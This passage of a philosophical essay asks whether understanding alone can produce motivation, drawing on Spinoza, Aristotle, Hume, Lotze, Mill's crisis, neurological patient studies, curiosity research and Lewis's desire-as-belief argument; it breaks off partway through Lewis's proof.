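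Spinoza does identify our essence with understanding. He says in the proof of 5p9 that the mind's essence consists solely in thought, and at the end of Part 4 he calls the part of us that understands the better part. On Bertman's reading, the capacity to know the truth is the essence of man, so preserving ourselves as human beings is bound up with fulfilling ourselves as knowers. But confused ideas are thoughts too, and Spinoza himself says in 3p9 that the mind strives to persevere both in so far as it has clear ideas and in so far as it has confused ones. A miser's confused love of money is then as much a part of his striving as his grasp of geometry.

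The best reply, I think many readers of Spinoza would agree, appeals to where the ideas come from.

For Spinoza, outside things help cause our confused ideas, but the mind alone causes its adequate ones. So a miser who grasps a proof acts from his own nature, while his craving for money partly reflects the power of whatever made him a miser. Understanding would then be what he strives for purely by his own power.

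Michael Della Rocca's interpretation would connect power and understanding even more closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy of Mind*, he has argued, controversially but influentially, that Spinoza's whole philosophy can be derived from a commitment to things being intelligible. If a mind's power is how much it can explain, then gaining power and understanding more are the same, and 4p26 follows fairly directly. But anyone who doubts that power and explanation are so closely related will also doubt 4p26.

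Spinoza doesn't treat "persevering in being" as just staying alive. If it meant only that, understanding would look like a means to survival, as knowing which mushrooms are poisonous is. But he says a man shouldn't save himself from death by treachery, because reason would then recommend treachery to everybody and people could have no common laws (4p72, note). He also says that a thing isn't more perfect for having lasted longer. And he suggests that a man can die without becoming a corpse, giving the example of a Spanish poet who recovered from an illness but had forgotten his past so completely that he didn't believe he had written his own plays.

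So for Spinoza, persevering in being seems closer to keeping one's nature than to surviving. This reading supports 4p26, since a being whose nature is to understand keeps its nature by understanding. It also explains how he ranks bodily goods. He says we need varied food because a body that can do many things makes the mind fitter for thinking. But the reading weakens the support from 3p6, which was plausible mainly because things seem to resist destruction. Spinoza hasn't shown that understanding is more than a means to survival unless "being" already means the activity of understanding, and defining it that way assumes a large part of what he needed to prove.

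Lin also points to Spinoza's argument that loving external goods makes us anxious, because keeping them depends on fortune. Reason therefore approves only of love for something internal to us, which turns out to be the perfection of our intellect. This is sensible advice, but it depends on our already wanting to be free of anxiety, so Hume could accept it as reasoning about means. It also overstates how safe the intellect is, since illness can damage it, as it did the Spanish poet's memory.

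### Seeing the better and doing the worse

Even if reason strives to understand, other desires might defeat it. Spinoza thought they often do, and his explanation is very close to Hume's.

Spinoza calls an emotion an "affect", by which he means a change in the body's power to act, together with the idea of that change. Joy goes with an increase in power and sadness with a decrease. According to 4p7, only a contrary and stronger affect can restrain or remove an affect. Spinoza adds in 4p14 that true knowledge of good and evil can restrain an affect only in so far as it is itself an affect, not by being true. Over sixty years later, Hume similarly argued that only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion.

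Spinoza illustrates the general point with the sun. When we look at it, we imagine it's about two hundred feet away. After we learn the real distance, we no longer make that mistake, but the sun still looks just as near, because the appearance comes from how the sun affects our bodies. Likewise, knowing the truth isn't enough by itself to remove an affect. Someone can know that a spider is harmless and still be afraid of it.

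Knowledge of good and evil has some force of its own. Spinoza holds that it is just joy or sadness that we are conscious of (4p8), and that everyone necessarily wants what he judges to be good (4p19). So in his view nobody makes such a judgment and remains wholly unmoved. In weakness of will, the resulting desire is weaker than the competing passion. The desire's strength depends only on our own power, whereas the passion's strength depends on external causes, which greatly surpass us (4p15).

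Some desires that come from true knowledge are especially easy to overcome. We feel less strongly about the future than about the present (4p16), and less still about what may never happen (4p17). Both apply to a smoker who knows what cigarettes do, because the disease is decades off and might not come, while the cigarette is in his hand. Spinoza quotes Ovid's Medea, who sees and approves the better course but follows the worse, and Ecclesiastes on how increasing knowledge increases sorrow. He says he makes these points because we have to know what reason can't do before we can work out what it can, not because it's better to be ignorant.

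This account has an advantage over Hume's appeal to calm passions. Spinoza doesn't need to find a hidden desire behind the judgment, because he thinks the judgment is already an affect. But his view rules out in advance anyone who judges something good and feels nothing, and it's not obvious that there are no such people.

Spinoza gives judgments of good and evil a surprisingly small role. Knowledge of evil is sadness, which a mind can't produce from its own nature, so all such knowledge is inadequate (4p64). People born free and led by reason alone would therefore have no concept of evil, and none of good either, since each concept depends on the other (4p68). He admits that nobody is born like that, but his argument implies that the desire to understand, in its purest form, doesn't depend on judging that understanding is good. This gives little support to moral realists who hope that reason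 will discover the correct ends and then pursue them.

### How an idea can have force

Spinoza disagrees with Hume about what ideas are. Hume treats them as mental pictures that can be in the mind without doing anything, but Spinoza says in 2p49 that the mind contains no volition except the affirmation or denial that an idea involves just by being an idea. In his example, anyone who properly conceives of a triangle already affirms that its angles equal two right angles, without a separate act of will. He concludes that will and intellect are the same thing.

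That seems right about some beliefs, but believing something about triangles isn't wanting anything. Some interpreters take a mind's striving to consist in affirming, which would connect believing with wanting. But this risks equivocation, because "affirm" then has to mean both accepting that something is so and working to keep something in existence. Others reply that Spinoza means acceptance throughout, but then he has to explain why accepting something should ever amount to pursuing it. 2p49 on its own shows at most that ideas do something within thought, and Hume's challenge was about action.

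Spinoza gives a fuller answer in 3p58 and 3p59. A mind feels joy when it considers its own power to act. Whenever it has an adequate idea, it knows that it has one, and so considers its own power. It therefore feels joy in understanding, and this joy is active because the mind itself causes it. Understanding also involves desire, since the mind strives to persevere whether its ideas are clear or confused. Sadness can't arise from understanding, because sadness is a loss of power and nothing loses power through its own activity. So joy and desire are the only affects that come from reason.

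Spinoza concludes that someone who does good out of fear isn't guided by reason (4p63). A sick man afraid of dying eats food he can't stand, while a healthy man enjoys his dinner and does himself more good by it. Similarly, a judge guided by reason condemns a guilty man out of love for the general welfare, without anger.

We can partly check the claim in 3p58 against experience. People often enjoy understanding something, though how reliably they do so is a question for psychology. The proof can't establish how strong the resulting desire will be, which matters because Spinoza concedes in 4p15 that passions can overcome such a desire.

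In Part 5 Spinoza explains how reason might gain power over the passions. A passion is a confused idea, so it stops being a passion once we form a clear idea of it (5p3). We can also separate an affect from the thought of its supposed external cause, and our love or hatred towards that cause then disappears (5p2). Finally, we can come to see that what happened was necessary. Spinoza observes that people grieve less over a loss when they realise they couldn't have prevented it, and that nobody pities babies for being unable to talk. These are fair observations, but many people have grieved terribly over deaths they knew were unavoidable.

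Spinoza has a better argument, based on time. An affect that comes from reason concerns properties that all things share, and these are always present to us, so the affect stays constant. Passions towards absent things fade unless something sustains them, and these passions gradually have to adapt to the affect from reason (5p7). This partly offsets the disadvantage of future goods in 4p16. Even so, he claims only that understanding will reduce the passions to a very small part of the mind, and grants that it may not destroy them.

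A note to 5p4 is particularly important for whether intellect supplies new ends. Spinoza says in it that the appetite through which a person is active is the same as the appetite through which he is passive. His example is that everyone wants others to live as he does. In someone who isn't guided by reason, this desire is ambition, which isn't very different from pride, and in someone who is, it is a virtue Spinoza calls piety. Understanding seems here to reform a desire the person already had. That would change how he pursues it, and perhaps its object, but reason wouldn't have created the desire.

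### The third kind of knowledge

The strongest case for a desire that begins in the intellect comes later in Part 5 and depends on a distinction between three kinds of knowledge. Spinoza illustrates them with an arithmetical example in a note to 2p40. Given three numbers, we want a fourth that stands to the third as the second stands to the first. Merchants multiply the second by the third and divide by the first, because a teacher told them to or because it has always worked. This is the first kind, which covers hearsay and unsystematic experience. Someone who has followed Euclid's proof has the second kind, reason, because they know the general property of proportional numbers that makes the rule work. But if the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, anyone can see at a glance that the fourth is 6, which is an example of the third kind, intuitive knowledge.

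In the larger case that interests Spinoza, intuitive knowledge goes from an adequate idea of certain attributes of God to adequate knowledge of the essence of particular things. He never makes very clear what this would be like in practice, and the number example is about the only one he gives. He seems to mean that one grasps why a particular thing is as it is directly from the nature of everything, without using a general rule.

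Spinoza calls understanding things in this way the mind's highest endeavour and highest virtue (5p25). He adds that the more capable the mind is of such understanding, the more it desires it (5p26). He thinks this is evident because, insofar as we conceive a mind to be capable of understanding in this way, we conceive it as determined to do so, and he takes such a determination to be a desire. This argument has the same weakness as the proof of 4p26. People can be good at something, such as doing crosswords quickly, without wanting to do more of it.

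In 5p28, Spinoza claims that the desire to know things by the third kind of knowledge can't arise from the first kind, but can arise from the second. So a person who had relied only on hearsay and experience would never come to want intuitive knowledge, but someone who had learned to reason might. If that's true, reasoning can produce a final desire that wasn't there before. Spinoza argues that clear ideas can't follow from confused ones, and that desires follow from ideas in the same way. The argument again depends on treating desires as a kind of consequence of ideas, but the claim is somewhat plausible as psychology, since it's hard to want a proof if you have never understood one.

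This kind of knowledge produces the highest contentment the mind can have (5p27), and with it what Spinoza calls the intellectual love of God. He defines love as joy accompanied by the idea of an external cause. Someone who understands things intuitively feels joy and conceives of God as its cause, and so loves God (5p32 and its corollary). God feels no joy or sadness, and so strictly speaking loves no one (5p17). A person who loves God can't try to be loved in return, because he would be wishing that God were not God (5p19).

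Spinoza also holds that this love is eternal (5p33). Joy is a passage to greater power, which takes time, so he adds that blessedness must consist in having perfection rather than in moving towards it. He has to say this if understanding is to be a state the mind can rest in as well as something it pursues. But he also treats the desire to understand as a striving, and it's difficult to see what a mind that already had perfection would still be striving for.

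### Did intellect supply the striving?

Spinoza's argument can be read in a Humean way. Every step depends on conatus, which nobody acquires by reasoning. Stones have it, people have it before they can think clearly, and Spinoza holds that nobody preserves his being for the sake of anything else (4p25). We should expect this of a final goal that people use intellect to pursue but didn't use it to choose. On this reading, Spinoza described one very general passion and worked out what an intelligent creature with that passion would do.

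Spinoza would answer that this misunderstands conatus. In Hume's picture, the intellect does nothing without a passion to direct it. For Spinoza, conatus can't be removed from a mind while leaving its intellect intact, because a mind's striving *is* its essence. In so far as the mind consists of adequate ideas, its striving is the activity of having them. Reason "demands nothing contrary to Nature" (4p18, note) because the reasoning mind is already part of nature and already striving. Spinoza would therefore rule out the indifferent agent.

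Spinoza's view is a real alternative to Hume's, but it supports the intellectualist less than it may seem to. Spinoza doesn't have to explain how reasoning could give a goal to an agent that had none, because he thinks every mind has a direction from the start. If his account of conatus fails, nothing else in the *Ethics* shows that understanding by itself would move anyone.

Even if Spinoza's account is right, the clip-maker could still exist. Spinoza would presumably trace its love of paperclips to external causes and call it a passion. But he says a passion can be so strong that it stays obstinately fixed (4p6), and the remedies in Part 5 work on someone who sets out to understand his own affects. An agent could be extremely good at predicting and planning without ever trying to understand its own. Much of its skill might even consist of rules that had always worked, like the merchants'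 rule for finding the fourth number. Such rules are knowledge of the first kind, and by 5p28 the highest desire can't arise from that kind of knowledge.

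## Does understanding bring its own satisfaction?

Spinoza thought that understanding is joyful by nature, and he called its highest form the intellectual love of God. Aristotle had made a similar claim about two thousand years earlier. In *Nicomachean Ethics* X.7, he argues that contemplation is the happiest human activity, by which he means dwelling on truths one already knows more than searching for new ones.

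Aristotle takes happiness to be an activity, not a mood, and he expects the happiest activity to belong to what he considers the best part of us, the intellect. He gives other reasons for ranking contemplation highest. People can contemplate for longer at a stretch than they can do anything else. A just man needs other people to treat justly, but a wise man can contemplate alone, even if he does it better with colleagues. Contemplation produces nothing beyond itself, whereas generals fight for the sake of peace. It is also the most pleasant virtuous activity, and Aristotle expects people who know to spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring.

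Most of these reasons would also apply to other pastimes. A man who likes watching the sea can do it alone, for hours, and for its own sake. So the argument depends mainly on the intellect's rank and the pleasure of using it. In chapter 4 of the same book, Aristotle says that when a sense or the intellect is in good condition and has a worthy object, pleasure completes its activity, as bloom completes youth. If that were true of all possible minds, any mind that understood well would enjoy it. But Aristotle was generalising from creatures that feel pleasure, and it's hard to see what would justify extending the claim to a mind that doesn't.

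Aristotle holds that understanding satisfies us, but he does not claim that it could give a goal to someone who had none. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that thought by itself moves nothing, and that only thought directed at some end does.

### Hume on the love of truth

Hume ends the book of the *Treatise* on the passions with the section *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, where he asks why anyone enjoys inquiry. He argues that truth doesn't please us merely because it is true. We can discover that two bodies are equal with compasses or by a mathematical proof. The conclusion is just as correct either way, and we are generally about as sure of it, but the proof gives us more pleasure. Ordinary arithmetic is as certain as the most profound algebra, but doing it is dull or even painful.

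Hume thinks the pleasure of understanding comes mainly from using our minds. We love to follow a mathematician's demonstrations, but we would get little entertainment from someone who just told us the results, however much we trusted him. We don't value what is easy, or even what is difficult if we learn it without effort.

These examples count against truth as the source of the pleasure, but not against *understanding*. Someone who measures the bodies with compasses, or takes a mathematician's word for it, learns that they are equal but not why. Aristotle and Spinoza could say that the proof pleases us because it explains something. To decide between effort and understanding, we would need a case where understanding is easy. One candidate is the fact that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is a square number. If you put down one dot, then wrap three dots around it in an L shape, then five, then seven, you get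 a four-by-four square, and you can see that the pattern will continue. This takes almost no effort, and many people find it delightful. Hume might say that even a moment's attention is exercise, but a long and clumsy proof of the same fact would be less enjoyable even though it takes more exercise.

Hume thinks the pleasure of discovering a truth depends on the truth's importance as well as on the mental exercise. Algebra problems are endless, yet few mathematicians enjoy solving them at random. This raises a puzzle for him, because many philosophers have ruined their health and neglected their fortunes in pursuit of truths they considered useful to the world, while showing no concern for anyone in it. If they became convinced that their discoveries had no important consequences, they would stop enjoying their studies, even though they don't care about the consequences themselves.

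Hume's solution starts from a man inspecting a city's fortifications. He enjoys seeing how well the ramparts and bastions would protect the inhabitants, though he may be an enemy who hates them. His pleasure comes from a faint, imagined sympathy that doesn't amount to caring about them. This feeling is too weak to sustain years of study, but Hume doesn't rely on it for that. He thinks the importance of a truth mainly serves to fix our attention, and that we get no pleasure from using our minds unless we're paying attention.

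Hume compares philosophy to hunting. A rich man will spend hours hunting to bring home half a dozen woodcock, though he would ignore ten times the profit in any other business. But he gets no satisfaction from shooting crows and magpies, because nobody eats them. Gamblers likewise give up a sure gain to play, yet don't enjoy playing for nothing. Neither the stake nor the game gives much pleasure alone, but together they do, just as two clear liquids can turn cloudy when mixed.

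Hume says that when we pursue something with passion, we come to care about the end itself, even if the passion came at first only from the pursuit. The hunter is annoyed when he misses, and the philosopher when he finds a mistake in his reasoning. So thinking about a problem can give someone a new desire to solve it, perhaps for its own sake. This comes closer to intellectualism than anything in Hume's argument about reason and the will. But the desire grows out of pleasure in the activity, which Hume attributes to the natural course of our affections and not to anything we have concluded, so a creature that got no pleasure from thinking wouldn't acquire the desire in this way.

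Hume and Aristotle also disagree about when the satisfaction comes. Hume thinks it comes mostly from the pursuit. If so, a mind that already understood everything would have little left to enjoy, and so might a mind so quick that it found nothing difficult. Aristotle thinks such a mind would be the happiest of all. Experience gives some support to both views, since people often lose interest in a crossword once they have finished it but also return to proofs they know by heart, as they do to music.

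Gossip needs a different explanation, because it involves no study. Some people have an insatiable desire to know what their neighbours are doing, and they have to rely on others to tell them. Hume traces this desire to the discomfort of doubt, when the mind keeps switching between ideas. Belief fixes one idea and stops the discomfort, so learning the answer is satisfying because it brings relief. We feel this discomfort only about things that strike us with some force, which is why a stranger may be indifferent to a town's affairs when he arrives but as curious as the natives after living there for a while.

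### An intellect that takes no interest

The German philosopher Hermann Lotze (1817–1881) asked what a mind that understood everything but felt nothing would lack. Few people read him now, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann Lotze* describes him as the most influential philosopher of his time in Germany, and perhaps in the world.

In *Outlines of Practical Philosophy*, lectures that his students recorded, Lotze imagines a perfect intelligence that can't feel pleasure or pain. It could hold things to be true or untrue, but he thinks it couldn't know what approving of something is, because approval is a feeling. In his view, a statement such as "this pleases" is worded like a judgment but doesn't express an act of thought.

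Lotze then imagines a world that contains only such beings. Some state *a* exists, and nobody is glad or troubled about it. Somebody could replace it with *b*, but nobody would be glad or troubled about *b* either, and the same goes for *c* and *d*. He sees no conceivable reason to bring about one of these states instead of another. He concludes that nothing in the world has any value until it has produced pleasure in some being.

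A moral realist wouldn't accept this conclusion. Perhaps *b* is better than *a*, and these beings have a reason to bring *b* about, even though none of them cares about that reason. Lotze answers that "good" and "pleasing" mean exactly the same, but he asserts this more than he argues for it. His example does make it plausible that beings with no interest in anything wouldn't *act* on such a reason.

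Even that depends on what counts as an interest. The paperclip-maker described earlier ranks possible outcomes and acts on its ranking, and nothing in the description requires it to feel anything. If an agent can have preferences without feelings, it can distinguish "I favour this" from "this is true" by what it does. Lotze may be right that an intellect needs something besides knowledge to favour one state over another, but he may be wrong that this has to be felt pleasure.

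Lotze equates the good with the pleasing, but he says there is no such thing as pleasure in general, any more than there is colour in general, and that each pleasure differs in kind from the others. He objects to treating things as mere means to our own enjoyment, and compares pleasure to the light that objects need to show their colours. He also holds that conscience tells us which pleasures are worth more. Moore (1901), in *The Ethical Aspect of Lotze's Metaphysics*, reports that critics attacked Lotze's doctrine of feeling as severely as anything in his philosophy. One difficulty is that if conscience ranks a kind man's pleasure above a cruel man's, the ranking seems to depend on something other than how much pleasure each man feels. Lotze could reply that conscience is itself a kind of feeling, but he would still have to explain why that feeling has authority over the others.

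In *Outlines of Psychology*, Lotze says he thinks feelings always accompany sensations, and that probably no idea is completely indifferent to us at first, though as we grow up we stop noticing the pleasure or pain. But he insists that nobody could deduce the feeling from the sensation. So every mind we know of may get some satisfaction or discomfort from what it takes in, without this following from the nature of knowing.

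Lotze goes further and claims that a spirit with insight into everything and no interest in anything wouldn't set itself apart as a self. It would know that it existed, but only as one thinking being among many. Moore quotes a passage from *Microcosmus* where Lotze says that without feeling, even an angel's intelligence couldn't make it aware of itself as an "I", while a crushed worm "undoubtedly distinguishes its own suffering from the rest of the world". Spinoza argues that a mind enjoys understanding because it enjoys considering its own power. Lotze's claim is speculative, but it exposes an assumption in that argument. His spirit would know how powerful it was the way it knew the height of a mountain, and we have no reason to think the knowledge would please it.

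Lotze disagrees with Aristotle about contemplation. He says that a merely contemplative life needs a special justification in each case, and that we should never prefer it to an active one as a rule.

### Mill's crisis

John Stuart Mill believed that something like this had happened to him. His father had given him an extraordinarily demanding education, and he grew up intending to reform the world. In chapter 5 of his *Autobiography*, he describes asking himself in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, whether he would be happy if all the changes he hoped for in institutions and opinions happened that instant. He realised that he wouldn't, and it seemed to him that he had nothing left to live for.

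Mill still thought his aims were good. He even thought that caring about other people was the surest source of happiness, but knowing this didn't make him care. He writes that he was left with "a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail".

Mill blamed the habit of analysis. His teachers had used praise and blame to associate pleasure with the public good and pain with whatever harmed it. He came to think that such associations are artificial and that analysis weakens them, because it separates ideas that only happen to go together. Analysis also strengthens our grasp of real causes and effects, so it makes us better at finding means even as it weakens our desire for the ends. He thought only desires that don't come from association, such as physical ones, were safe from analysis.

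This is the opposite of what Spinoza would lead us to expect, but Mill is a single witness who wrote about these events decades later. He says he was in a dull state of nerves at the time, and a modern reader will suspect depression, which might have caused the loss of feeling without analysis. His theory of association also influenced what he looked for. Still, his account shows fairly well that a person can go on believing that an end is good, and reasoning competently about it, while getting no satisfaction from the thought of reaching it.

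Mill's recovery didn't begin with an argument either. He was reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, and cried at the passage where the author, still a boy, loses his father and resolves to take his place in the family. Mill was relieved to find that he could still feel something. Later he got a great deal from Wordsworth's poems. He never gave up analysis, but concluded that people have to cultivate their feelings as well.

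### Patients who know what to do

Mill's loss of feeling was temporary and may have had many causes. Neurologists have studied patients whose brain damage changed their emotions and choices but left most of their intellect intact. The best known is EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio (1985) described in *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition after Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation*. He was a successful accountant with a family until age 35, when surgeons removed a large tumour along with parts of the frontal lobes above the eyes.

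EVR did well on intelligence tests after the operation, but he couldn't run his life. He lost job after job, put his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, went bankrupt, and divorced twice. Small decisions took him hours. When trying to choose a restaurant, he would go over each one's menu, seating and atmosphere, and drive past to see how busy it was, but he still couldn't settle on one.

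Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient with Acquired Sociopathy*, tested whether the patient EVR had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They asked him to think of solutions to social problems, foresee the consequences of actions, plan the steps to a social goal, predict how situations in cartoons would turn out, and reason about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. He performed as well as healthy people or better. In *Descartes' Error*, Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, whom readers generally take to be EVR. After listing many sensible options during one of these tests, Elliot remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio also reports that topics that had once moved Elliot strongly no longer did.

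EVR still wanted to eat out and to earn a living, so his case isn't the example of intellect without motivation that it appears to be. He had trouble using those wants and a great deal of relevant knowledge to reach a decision, so his case is better evidence about choosing than about final goals. He was also only one patient, and in the tests he talked about choices without having to live with the results.

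The Iowa gambling task was an attempt to study the problem in the laboratory. In *Insensitivity to Future Consequences following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Bechara and colleagues (1994) gave people $2,000 in play money and had them pick 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins some money, and some also carry a penalty.

| Decks | Win per card | Wins over ten cards | Penalties over ten cards | Net result |
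|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy people sampled all the decks and then moved towards C and D. A small group of patients with damage similar to EVR's kept preferring A and B. EVR did no better when the researchers tested him again months later.

In a 1997 follow-up, Bechara and colleagues measured how much the players sweated. Ten healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and they started favoring the good decks before they could explain why. Six patients showed no such response. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing badly. Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that bodily feelings attached to past outcomes steer our choices, often before we know the reasons.

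Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged part of this in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*. They thought the earlier study's questions were too vague to detect what people knew, so they asked healthy players much more specific ones, such as how good each deck was and what it would pay on average. Players who chose well could nearly always report knowledge that justified the choice. The task therefore gives little reason to think feelings guide people before they know anything.

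A rival explanation of the patients' behaviour is that they may lack the ability to reverse a habit. Decks A and B look better at first because their big penalties come later, so a player has to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with this kind of damage chose about as well as healthy people.

I think EVR's daily life is stronger evidence about feeling than the gambling results, which are weaker than Damasio's readers often suppose. Together they make it likely that people choose badly when the systems that normally give weight to outcomes are damaged, even if they otherwise reason well. They don't show that every agent must have feelings to choose, just as the fact that humans need lungs to get oxygen doesn't show that trout do.

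### Is learning rewarding?

Brain imaging gives some support to the claim that people find learning rewarding. For *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, Kang and colleagues (2009) scanned 19 students while they read 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). The students guessed each answer, rated their curiosity and confidence, and then saw the correct answer. The caudate nucleus, which also responds when people expect money and other rewards, was more active when the students were more curious.

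Two further experiments supported this interpretation. In one, people who had guessed wrong were more likely to remember the correct answer one to two weeks later if they had been curious about it. In the other, people gave up scarce tokens or waited longer to see the answers that interested them most. These behavioural results matter because the caudate is also involved in learning and in preparing to act, so activity there doesn't prove enjoyment. In *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit*, Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014) also found that regions that use dopamine and respond to reward became more active while people waited for an answer they were curious about.

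Both studies found this activity before the answer appeared, which suggests that it reflects curiosity more than the satisfaction of knowing. Wanting something and enjoying it can occur separately. The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine won't seek food, but still lick their lips when sugar reaches their tongues.

Trivia is also a poor test of Aristotle's claim. The students read the answers on a screen, without working anything out or coming to understand why the answers were true. This is much closer to Hume's curiosity about the neighbours than to his love of truth. Kang and colleagues found that curiosity was highest when people were moderately unsure of the answer, much as we would expect if curiosity came from the discomfort of doubt. To test contemplation, a study would need to observe people thinking about something they already understood.

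Even a perfect study of that kind would cover only human brains, while Aristotle and Spinoza can be read as making a claim about every mind that understands. A single mind that understood without enjoying it would refute that claim. Mill seems to come close to being such a mind. He kept up his usual work through the winter of his crisis and wrote several speeches for a debating society, but he took no pleasure in any of it and could later remember almost nothing about that year.

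An Aristotelian could reply that Mill's intellect was in poor condition, so its activity lacked the pleasure that normally completes it. That reply would be fair if there were some other sign of poor condition, such as bad arguments in the speeches. Without one, the claim that a healthy intellect always enjoys understanding would be true only because we refuse to call an intellect healthy unless it enjoys understanding.

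## Can a belief about what is good do the work of a desire?

Mill could still judge that his aims were good after he had stopped caring about them. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who knows which of two courses is better will take the worse one. This leaves little room for a case like Mill's, at least where action is concerned. If Socrates were right about every agent, teaching an agent what is good would be enough to make it pursue the good.

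### Socrates and the art of measurement

Socrates says most people think that anger, pleasure or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. When a man does something he knows to be bad, they explain that pleasure overcame him. Socrates gets them to admit that they call a pleasure bad only when it leads to greater pain or deprives them of greater pleasures. So by "good" they mean only "pleasant in the long run", and he can replace "pleasure" with "the good" in their explanation. The man then does what he knows to be bad because the good overcame him, which Socrates finds ridiculous.

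His own explanation is that the man measured badly. Pleasures close at hand look larger than they are, just as nearby objects do, and an art of measurement would correct the error. On this account, a drinker who has another glass has underestimated tomorrow's headache.

This gives knowledge less power than it seems to. A correct measurement changes what the drinker does only if he already wants the most pleasant life he can get, and Hume could accept that. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) similarly traces Plato's view to a belief that all agents are mainly self-interested. (Scholars disagree about whether Socrates himself thinks that the good is the pleasant, or only borrows the idea from the people he is arguing with.)

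The standing objection is weakness of will. The philosopher Donald Davidson posed the problem as three claims that each look true but seem inconsistent:

- If someone wants to do x more than y, and thinks they are free to do either, they will do x if they intentionally do either.
- If someone judges that it would be better to do x than y, they want to do x more than y.
- People sometimes do y intentionally while judging that x would be better.

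Davidson tried to keep all three claims by distinguishing between judging that x is better all things considered and judging outright that x is better. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* objects that this only rephrases the problem, and rejects the claim that people want more whatever they judge better. That claim is the natural one to give up, because it would make the strength of our desires match our judgments exactly. Motivational internalism is the weaker view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Weakness of will doesn't refute this view, because a weak-willed person may still have some motivation to take the better course.

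An agent may also want something without judging it to be good. Velleman complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he sees some value in it. He doubts that a capacity as general as agency could require such a narrow outlook.

### Direction of fit

Humeans also have a general argument that judging and wanting are different states. It starts from the contrast between revising beliefs to fit the world and trying to change the world to fit intentions or desires. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the contrast with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list. If the shopper's list doesn't match, he has bought the wrong things, and rewriting the list won't fix that. Philosophers say the two lists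 have opposite directions of fit.

Michael Smith, whom Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes as the Humean view's most prominent contemporary defender, turned this contrast into an argument about motivation. As Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who has a motivating reason, meaning a state of mind that could explain an action, has a goal.
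2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. A state that the world has to fit is a desire.
4. So nobody has a motivating reason without a desire.

Smith explains "has to fit" by what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that the window is shut tends to disappear when you see that it is open, whereas a desire that it be shut tends to remain and disposes you to get up and shut it.

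But some desires do fade when we see that they won't be satisfied, and some beliefs survive any amount of evidence. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) rejects Smith's analysis and argues that we should understand the contrast normatively, in terms of how beliefs and desires *ought* to respond. A moral realist can then say that we ought to give up a desire when its object turns out to be worthless, much as we ought to give up a belief when it turns out to be false. Humeans will disagree, but on this reading they can't use direction of fit to settle the matter.

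Even if Smith's argument is sound, it shows only that a desire is present whenever somebody acts, not where the desire came from. *Desire and motivation* describes rationalists who agree that nobody acts intentionally without a desire, but who think that some beliefs produce desires directly. On their view, believing that you have a moral obligation to give $200 to Oxfam can make you want to give it. Smith's argument therefore supports the Humean claim that action requires a desire, but not the claim that no belief can produce one. An intellectualist needs to deny only the second claim. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith in the same journal, likewise objects that he misses the central issue and gives no argument that would settle it.

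### States that are both

Some philosophers instead reject the assumption that a mental state can have only one direction of fit. John McDowell argued that a virtuous person sees a situation in a way that would move anyone who shared it. On his view, someone who properly appreciates that a guest is shy and easily hurt is motivated by that appreciation to be gentle with him. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires".

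A besire need not be contradictory, even though it would have to change with the facts like a belief and persist despite them like a desire, because these two roles can concern different things. A hostess's besire could end if she learned that gentleness wasn't called for, but persist when she knew that she hadn't yet been gentle.

A more serious problem is that a person seems able to keep believing that something is good after losing the desire for it, as Mill did in his crisis. If the desire can vanish while the belief remains, we have good reason to think that they were two states all along. McDowell could answer that a person who has stopped caring no longer sees things as he did, even if he uses the same words. Perhaps Mill was only remembering a conviction he no longer held. But unless we can tell whether his view of the world had changed without relying on his lack of motivation, no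 case could ever count against besires.

### Lewis's proof

The philosopher David Lewis looked for a test that didn't depend on interpreting anyone's inner life. In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), he imagines an example an opponent might give. A university department has to choose between two candidates, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but he is a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. You seem to have acted on this belief against all your desires.

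Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. You feel enthusiastic about having Neiss as a colleague and not about hiring Meane, the best candidate, but you may desire both. This repeats Hume's account of calm passions and has the same weakness, because the opponent can say that the cold desire is just the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis therefore asks what would follow if the desire were just that belief.

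He used decision theory, which represents a rational agent's beliefs by probabilities, or credences, and its desires by values. Let A be the proposition that the department hires Meane, and let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A is good. The Desire-as-Belief thesis is that a rational agent desires A exactly as much as it believes that A is good:

V(A) = C(A°)

Here V(A) is how desirable the agent finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C(A°) is its credence that A is good. So someone who is 70% sure that hiring Meane would be good wants it to degree 0.7. In a passage quoted in *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004), Lewis says the thesis also covers besires, which are single states that play the roles of both belief and desire. He regards talk of besires as equivalent to talk of desires necessarily connected to beliefs.

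Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, gives a simpler proof than the original. It goes like this:

1. Before the agent learns whether A is true, V(A) = C(A°).
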